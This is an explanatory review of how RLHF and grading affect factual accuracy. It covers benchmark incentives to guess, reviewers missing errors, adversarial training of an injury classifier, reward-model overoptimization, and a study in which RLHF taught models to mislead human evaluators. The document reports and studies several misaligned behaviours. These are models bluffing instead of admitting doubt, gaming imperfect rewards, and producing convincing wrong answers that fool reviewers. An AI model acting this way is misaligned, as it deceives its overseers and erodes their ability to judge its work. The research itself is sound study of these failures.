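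In this experiment, the model judged helpfulness and an automatic check judged accuracy, so none of the preference labels came from people. The result is good evidence that rewarding accuracy separately works, but it is little evidence of whether human reviewers could provide the same signal. The training and the test both relied on automatic checks of short claims, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

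*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) had a similar aim but a more modest result. Researchers trained a reward model on factual preferences, using questions based on wiki pages along with general data, and then used it to train five chat models. TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points for four of them and fell by 0.6 for the other. One point on this test is about eight questions, so only the larger gains are convincing.

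### Why a model might guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' fabrication to how developers test them. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

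Two hypothetical models can both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one outputs "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point (confidence threshold of 50%) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points (confidence threshold of 75%) | 60 | −20 |

Without a penalty, the guessing model leads by 10 points, even though 30% of its answers are false. Any penalty above a third of a point reverses the order. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula, *t*/(1 − *t*), gives 3.)

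Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main benchmarks and state the threshold in each question. They argue that separate tests for fabrication won't be enough, because a model that does well on them by abstaining will still score worse on the many tests that reward guessing. Stating the threshold matters because no single level of caution suits every use. A model that adjusts its answers to the stated threshold can do well at any threshold.

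Their argument is mainly about benchmarks rather than training rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to RLHF, on the grounds that reviewers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and reward models inherit this preference. If so, a model might learn to guess even if nobody compared models by their benchmark scores.

Penalties are also harder to apply when people do the marking. Suppose reviewers notice only a share *c* of wrong answers and give the rest full marks. With a threshold of *t*, a model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

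1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*/(1 − *t*).

Answering then earns more reward on average than abstaining whenever *p* is greater than 1 − (1 − *t*)/*c*. With a threshold of 90%, if reviewers catch every mistake, the model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. If they catch half, it gains by answering when it is more than 80% sure. If they catch one in ten, it gains by answering unless it is certain to be wrong. Reviewers can only penalise the errors they find, so they could follow their instructions perfectly and still train the model to bluff.

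### Objections to the guessing argument

Human feedback can teach a model to abstain rather than answer confidently, although too much abstaining makes it less useful. OpenAI told InstructGPT's reviewers to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. When a prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to withhold an answer rather than state a falsehood.

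A penalty also cannot prevent mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. If a model assigns 95% confidence to a popular myth, it will still give the myth as its answer when the threshold for answering is 90%. The scheme depends on the model having a good estimate of its own accuracy, and GPT-4's probabilities no longer provided one after post-training.

Some errors come from a lack of ability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably finds the one D. Changing how "I don't know" is graded might have led DeepSeek-V3 to decline the question, but DeepSeek-R1 could answer it because it reasoned better. Access to search can also help with missing facts. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that a search sometimes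 finds nothing useful, and that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when that happens.

The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading. The most important gap is experimental evidence of how much of the fabrication in real models results from that grading. To get this evidence, a developer would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results.

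### Rewards for accuracy and for admitting doubt

When researchers reward a model for the percentage of its claims that are correct, the safest answer is a short one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that earlier training of this kind tended to produce shorter, less detailed answers. If the reward also counts detail, the model can raise its score by filling its answer with true but irrelevant facts.

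*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses both problems by starting from a list of the facts a good answer should contain. Its ideal objective is a weighted sum of recall (the share of those facts the answer includes), precision (the share of the answer's claims that are true) and helpfulness.

Suppose the list for a question about the history of coffee has ten facts. Leaving out the helpfulness term and weighting the other two equally gives these scores:

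| Answer | Recall | Precision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims, all true and on the list | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 12 claims, 9 true, 8 of them on the list | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| 30 true claims about tea | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The irrelevant answer now comes last, but the answer with three false claims comes first because it covers much more of the subject. Whether this ranking is right depends on the use. Doubling the weight on precision would make the first two answers tie at 2.30, and any higher weight would put the short, fully accurate answer first. A developer might prefer that in a medical setting.

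No one can list every relevant fact for every question, so the training uses a checklist of facts that the researchers have verified and the original model can already state, along with a reward model trained to recognise true claims. Neither needs a web search during training, which would be slow and expensive. Limiting the checklist to facts the model can already state also avoids the problem in the biography experiment, where the model learned to imitate detail without having the facts. However, such training can only help the model express what it has already learned. The final tests use retrieved evidence, so they can reveal claims that the reward model wrongly accepted.

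A model can also keep an uncertain claim and say how uncertain it is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to express confidence within longer answers, and tested them on question-answering datasets, where the correct answers are known. The models were significantly better calibrated than models trained with reinforcement learning for factuality alone, and at least as accurate. They were much less accurate than GPT-4 but about as well calibrated.

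### What error rates for finished models leave out

In 2025, models still made up facts after years of training with human feedback. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. The system cards that developers publish with new models can show how often a model makes such mistakes on a particular test, but readers cannot tell from them how much human feedback affected the result, because a new model usually also differs from the last in its pretraining data, reasoning, search tools and use of verifiable rewards.

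A model can also fabricate less without giving more correct answers. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test, getting 80 right and 20 wrong. After further training, it gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 35. Its fabrication rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, and the share of its answers that are right has risen from 80% to 92%, but users receive 20 fewer correct answers. A doctor checking a drug dose might welcome the change, while someone looking for ideas to investigate might prefer the original model.

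To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer would need to save a copy of the model just before that training, then test the versions from before and after on the same questions with the same tools. The developer would have to count right, wrong and declined answers separately, and count the claims in longer answers. Experts with enough time to check each claim would have to mark the answers, since ordinary reviewers would miss some of the same errors they missed during training.

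## Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers can miss a mistake in two ways. They may read an output with a subtle error and accept it, as the reviewer in the leap-year example accepted Answer B. Or the error may be so rare that it never appears among the outputs engineers collect for labelling. More time for each output would help reviewers catch subtle errors, and a larger sample would expose more of the rare ones, but neither would help much with the other problem.

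### Mistakes in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied which faults a single quality score reflects. They hired reviewers through Prolific to judge news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group marked whether each output contained each of ten kinds of error. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Across 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's text lowered it much less.

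The yes/no marks could be wrong too. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they varied how the answers sounded and compared reviewers' marks with their own more careful ones. They varied the answers by giving the model instructions that the reviewers could not see. One told it to respond cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well. A third asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for complex language and technical terms. Other reviewers' ratings of the answers' tone confirmed that the instructions had worked.

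Reviewers marked 1,500 answers from five now-outdated models, and the researchers checked 300 of them. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

| Hidden instruction | Reviewers | Researchers | Gap (percentage points, before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
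| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Reviewers caught at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, 57% in cautious answers and 9% in assertive ones. These upper limits assume that every answer they marked did contain an error. The researchers found more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but the reviewers reported fewer. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors reviewers reported.

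The researchers told reviewers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings were just over £13 an hour, so a typical reviewer spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. The researchers also used the most common of several reviewers' marks, so the others could outvote a reviewer who found a wrong date.

First impressions may also have influenced the marks. To test attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed reviewers an answer written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and reviewers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Reviewers still reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people decide early whether an answer is bad and then expect to find other faults in it. The same habit could lead reviewers to miss errors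 in an answer that makes a good first impression.

The researchers admit that their own marks are not a perfect standard, and they marked only 300 answers. That is about 60 for each of the five kinds of instruction, so the rates for cautious and assertive answers are based on roughly 6 and 14 wrong answers, and the difference could be partly chance. The gap for ordinary answers is harder to dismiss, because the researchers found about 12 wrong answers, compared with the 2 or 3 expected from the reviewers' rate. Reviewers had also agreed with each other reasonably well about factual errors in the first experiment, which is another case of judgements that are consistent but not valid.

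Assertive answers also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores. But a reward model trained on these scores would probably learn to reward an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the two models also differed in other ways. Command's results do show that an answer can get a good rating with a less assertive tone.

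When reviewers looked for specific errors before rating an answer, their ratings reflected those errors more closely. Asking about errors first is therefore an easy way to give accuracy more influence over the score, although only for the errors that reviewers find.

Training a model to use a pleasing tone can also make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers trained models to sound warmer and then tested them on questions with known answers. The chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The experiment did not test reviewers, but guidelines for reviewers, including OpenAI's leaked ones, ask for warmth. A reviewer who rewards warmth and misses subtle errors would give a model higher marks as it became warmer and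 less accurate.

### Checking answers to harder questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether people check a model's answers more carefully when the question is hard. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families five kinds of task: sums, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of what percentage of others would fail it. Participants then judged models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

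Participants often accepted wrong answers at almost every level of difficulty, except on easy sums and on anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are generally simple to check. The anagram "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty of 97, but anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by crossing off the letters. A question about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, has a difficulty of 93, and checking the answer requires a map and population figures. How often reviewers miss errors may therefore depend more on how hard an answer is to check than on how hard it was to produce.

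Participants could recognise hard questions, but they did not reject a larger share of the answers to them, even though the models got more of these questions wrong. For example, if people reject 20% of answers at every level of difficulty and 60% of the answers to hard questions are wrong, they will accept wrong answers to at least 40% of the hard questions, even if every answer they reject is wrong.

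Zhou and colleagues also found that later models gave wrong answers where earlier ones had avoided answering. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model of 2020 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 version trained with RLHF, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

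To measure this, the researchers divided the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong and avoidant answers together. Suppose an early model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, and a later one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The later model is much more accurate, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, compared with 38% for the early model.

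Human feedback is only part of the explanation. In each of nine pairs of models, both models had the same pretraining and one was trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, but only the three LLaMA pairs involved RLHF. The six BLOOM pairs involved ordinary fine-tuning on many tasks. The models without the further training often avoided a question by producing text that did not answer it, which was not a sign of caution. The further-trained models were more likely to answer that they did not know. However, plausible wrong answers are harder for reviewers to reject than irrelevant text.

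Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, goes further in AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, saying that user supervision "is not the solution". The experiment supports this for the people it tested, who were mostly not experts. It is weaker evidence about specialists, or about people who check particular things at set points in a project.

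*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports better results from checks of that kind. In HLER, its system for AI-assisted social science, people review the work at fixed stages and can stop it. This sharply reduced critical failures compared with an unconstrained AI, which could turn infeasible analyses and weak designs into papers that looked ready to publish. The benefit was largest for a historical dataset that rarely appears in the published literature. But many projects still failed the hardest criterion, whether the research design could support its causal conclusions, which a project can fail even when all its numbers are right.

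The models that Zhou and colleagues studied date from 2020 to 2023 and did not use tools or extended reasoning. The researchers later collected examples of similar failures in four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, the o1 models spent more than 100 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is.

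*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a set of fairly simple benchmarks and verified every remaining model error by hand. On most of the original benchmarks, the majority of apparent model errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. Almost every leading model of early 2025 still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

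Comparing different models' answers does not always expose errors. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, all the models scored close to the maximum, but models from different families made identical mistakes on the hardest questions. A reviewer who took their agreement as confirmation would accept those mistakes. These newer results are about models, not reviewers, so they do not show whether reviewers have become better or worse at catching errors since 2024.

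### False alarms when most outputs are right

As a model improves, fewer of its outputs are wrong. If reviewers' error rates stay the same, a larger share of their "bad" labels will then be false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also labels 5% of the right ones "bad". The reviewer labels 555 outputs "bad", and 495 of them are right.

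| Output | Marked bad | Marked good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Of the 555 outputs marked bad, only 60 (11%) are wrong. The other 495 bad labels penalise right answers, and 40 wrong answers are marked good. The reviewer labels 94.65% of the outputs correctly, which is less than the 99% that someone would get by marking everything good without reading it.

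If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, the reviewer catches a share *c* of them and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of "bad" labels that are correct is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same reviewer's "bad" labels are much more accurate with a weaker model. If 20% of outputs are wrong, about the rate that Hosking and colleagues found in ordinary answers, the reviewer marks 1,200 wrong outputs and 400 right ones as bad, so 75% of the "bad" labels are correct. With the better model, only 11% of the "bad" labels are correct, although the reviewer is equally skilled in both cases.

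Reducing false alarms would improve the "bad" labels more than catching more errors would. If the reviewer caught 90% of the wrong outputs instead of 60%, the share of "bad" labels that are correct would rise from 11% to only 15%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 38%. An engineer who plans to train on penalties therefore has good reason to ask an expert to recheck the outputs marked bad. The expert would read 555 outputs instead of 10,000, but the 40 missed errors would remain among the "good" examples.

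False alarms also distort estimates of how often the model is wrong. The reviewer marks 5.55% of outputs as bad, over five times the true rate. An engineer who knew the reviewer's error rates could correct the estimate:

(0.0555 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.01.

But a small mistake about the false-alarm rate would make the correction unreliable. If the engineer believed the false-alarm rate was 4.5%, the estimated error rate would be 1.9%. If the engineer believed it was 5.5%, the estimate would be 0.09%. The engineer therefore cannot tell from this reviewer's labels whether the model is wrong once in 50 answers or once in 1,000.

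One answer in every preference pair gets the "rejected" label whatever its quality, so pairs do not have false alarms in the same sense, but rare errors cause a related problem. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 198 of 10,000 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. In 9,801 pairs both answers are right, so reviewers must choose on other grounds, such as detail or tone. Even if they chose correctly in all 198 pairs, about 50 times as many labels would contain no information about correctness.

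### How many clean samples it takes

Some failures are so rare that a sample contains none of them. To find out what a clean sample proves, suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each output and engineers draw *n* outputs independently. The probability that none of them is a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

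(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model produces *n* outputs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 outputs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the 0.1% claim would take about 4,700 outputs.

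A failure rate that seems low in a test can still mean many failures in use. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 1,000 failures daily. This calculation also assumes that the test outputs resemble the ones users will get. Three thousand answers to everyday questions with no failures would be little evidence that a model answers questions about drug doses reliably.

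The figure of 3,000 holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they catch 60%, they will notice failures at a rate of 0.6 × *p*, so the engineers need 3/(0.6 × 0.001) = 5,000 samples without a detected failure. If they also mistake 5% of good outputs for bad ones, they will flag about 250 outputs even when all 5,000 are good, and someone more reliable will have to check those 250 before calling the sample clean.

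The 60% may also be an average of very different rates for different kinds of failure. For example, reviewers might catch every insult but miss every wrong drug interaction. A sample in which they found no failures, however large, would then provide no evidence about whether the model gets drug interactions right, because reviewers would have approved the wrong ones too.

Training data, like test data, often lacks examples of rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million outputs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 100,000. If it does appear, a reviewer still has to notice it, and a single label may have little effect on the reward model.

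### Searching for failures

Developers can look for rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that a model handles badly, and engineers train the model on those inputs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported the work in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They wanted a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. They chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic failures because ordinary reviewers could recognise an injury.

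One model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored too high. Like a reward model, the classifier learned to imitate people's judgements. Reviewers labelled each example as injurious, not injurious or unsure, and "unsure" counted as injurious. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

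More than 100 people labelled examples, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. The initial classifier trained on 166,210 examples, which the researchers had selected to include more injuries than usual. They then attacked it in three ways and added the results to its training:

- People wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%.
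- GPT-3 paraphrased successful examples to make 12,514 more.
- People rewrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

The training made the classifier harder to fool. People took 26 minutes to find a new example that it missed when they used the rewriting tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes when they didn't, up from 20. The examples they found also tended to be less blatant. In one that fooled the original classifier, a character says of someone's hand, "It's your only one!", which implies the loss of the other.

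Adversarial training did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. The researchers collected 100,033 new examples without searching for injuries, and reviewers found injuries in 2,447 of them. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. All four used a very strict threshold, discarding any sentence with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of injury, so they also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Reviewers liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. False alarms matter little when a story can continue in many acceptable ways, but they would be a much bigger problem for a question with one right answer.

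Failures were so rare that even 100,000 labels could not show which classifier was better. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 3.0 in 100,000 sentences would still contain an injury after filtering by the original classifier, and 2.2 after filtering by the final one. Both uncertainty ranges extended down to zero. If the two estimates were exactly right, confirming the difference would take roughly three million labelled sentences from each system.

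Labelling mistakes also matter more when failures are this rare. Two reviewers judged each test example, and a third person decided the 391 of 100,033 (0.4%) on which they disagreed. Agreement was excellent, but there were still over 100 times as many disputed labels as missed injuries. A few wrong decisions could have doubled the number of misses or reduced it to zero. Reviewers disagreed on 10.2% of the examples that people had written to fool the classifier.

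In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the work had fallen well short of its goal and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. The classifier still missed injuries in randomly chosen stories and still missed obvious injuries. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

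The post suggests several reasons. The classifier was too small to learn much from the adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50% instead of about 0.2%, it classified more than 99% of the rewritten examples in the validation set as harmless, although reviewers had labelled 79% of those in the training set as injurious. Reviewers had also concentrated on borderline injuries, because their instructions were to get the lowest score they could while keeping the example injurious. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks, which would make new attacks harder without making ordinary stories safer.

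Ziegler did not think the result proved that adversarial training fails, since a larger model and more frequent retraining might have done better. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, so it could test ideas faster than with human labelling. The experiment shows a limit of searching for failures in RLHF. If reviewers take twice as long to find one, the model has become more resistant to their way of searching, but its failure rate in ordinary use may not have changed.

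### Failures that come and go

More recent studies measure failures that are easier to sample, where a model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most models were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several failed completely in one run and did so well in another that a reviewer who saw only the good run would have ranked them among the best.

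Three runs are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that fails 10% of the time will complete three runs without a failure 73% of the time. The rule of three is too rough for such a small sample, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 63% on the failure rate after three clean runs.

Small changes to a prompt can also turn a success into a failure. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter score that falls when a model cannot handle slight variations of the same request. On instructions about the number of words in an answer, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. A reviewer who judges one answer to one version of a prompt gives it the same "good" label whether or not the model can handle the variations.

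## What happens when training rewards errors that reviewers miss

If a made-up statistic earns the same reward as a real one and is easier to produce, training will make made-up statistics more common. This can happen because the reward model copies reviewers' judgements badly or because the judgements themselves are wrong. Researchers have measured the effects of inaccurate reward models in detail, but they have less evidence about mistakes that reviewers miss.

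### A reward that rises while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human labels. They replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, the "gold" rewards, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised a policy against the smaller models' scores, and measured how the gold reward changed.

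They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the training reward kept rising.

Simple formulas fitted these curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, then

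- gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*) for best-of-*n* sampling;
- gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* × ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it still held up to *n* = 60,000.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold reward is therefore about 0.75 when the reward model picks from 6 answers, peaks at 1 when it picks from about 150, and falls back to 0.75 when it picks from 22,000. Someone who saw only the training reward would think the answers picked from 22,000 were by far the best.

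Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the rewards. The first is that the training reward adds random noise to the true reward. If both follow bell curves of the same width, picking the highest score selects for noise as much as for quality, so only half of any gain in the training reward is real. This slows improvement but cannot make quality fall. The second is that the policy reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which can make quality fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length in answers far longer than anyone would want.

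Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

A larger policy did not make over-optimisation worse. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward the policy could reach at a given distance. The researchers warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

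These models are now historical, and the experiment had no reviewers to mislead because the gold rewards were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that people can choose answers that only appear to be what they want, but treat this as a separate source of over-optimisation that their experiment leaves out. Reviewers could have noticed the kind of decline the experiment measured by comparing answers from before and after the peak. If reviewers miss the same errors as the reward model, their approval can keep rising while correctness falls.

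### What later studies add

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. The experiments used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality, and correcting for answer length did not prevent quality from declining.

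The most detailed recent follow-up comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They wanted to know how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the improvement in true reward can be no larger than

*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where *σ* is the spread of true rewards, *K* is the limit on the KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the minimum sets the limit. If *p* is 0.01 and *M* is 300,000, the data term is about 8.7, so moving further than that from the reference model cannot raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 12%.

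To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest reward model, growth with ln *M* fitted almost as well, and returns shrink rapidly either way. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. But the gold model supplied all the labels in place of people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

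Engineers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements of the policy's new answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds adds *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains. Fresh labels help most with answers that look strange to people. If reviewers cannot see what is wrong with the new answers, they will approve them again in the next round.

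The effect of a reward model's mistakes also depends on which answers it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward that ranks the best answers in reverse order with one that does the same to the worst answers. When the mistakes are among the best answers, performance can look acceptable at first and then collapse as the policy moves further from the original model. A reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly can still produce nearly ideal results. Subtle errors are therefore especially harmful, because a convincing wrong answer gets a score near the top.

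*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect reward can cause quality to rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on 320 legal test questions fell by 43 percentage points after training with GRPO. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early in the 476-step run. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%. These questions had an answer key, so it was easy to see when accuracy peaked and stop there, but a developer who relied on readers impressed by citations might have kept the final version.

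### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used about 150 hours of human judgements to test whether training against an imperfect reward also misleads people. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness, human approval and training reward separately.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult problems, each with an average of 34 tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The researchers first trained Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B to imitate good answers, then used PPO to train them on three different rewards:

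- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study, in which they had no time limit.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward imitated reviewers in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers. True correctness correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at only 0.49.

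For the final evaluation, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. The researchers had dropped other candidates after a trial, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, though reading 5,000 tokens in that time would mean reading well over 1,000 words a minute. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, and none of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

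Reviewers rated how confident they were that the output was right, and a rating above 50% counted as approval. To compare false positives fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
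| Reviewers' wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but reviewers accepted far more wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, they did worse than someone tossing a coin.

Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes when judging the model's outputs after RLHF, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people. The reviewers were also no less careful. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

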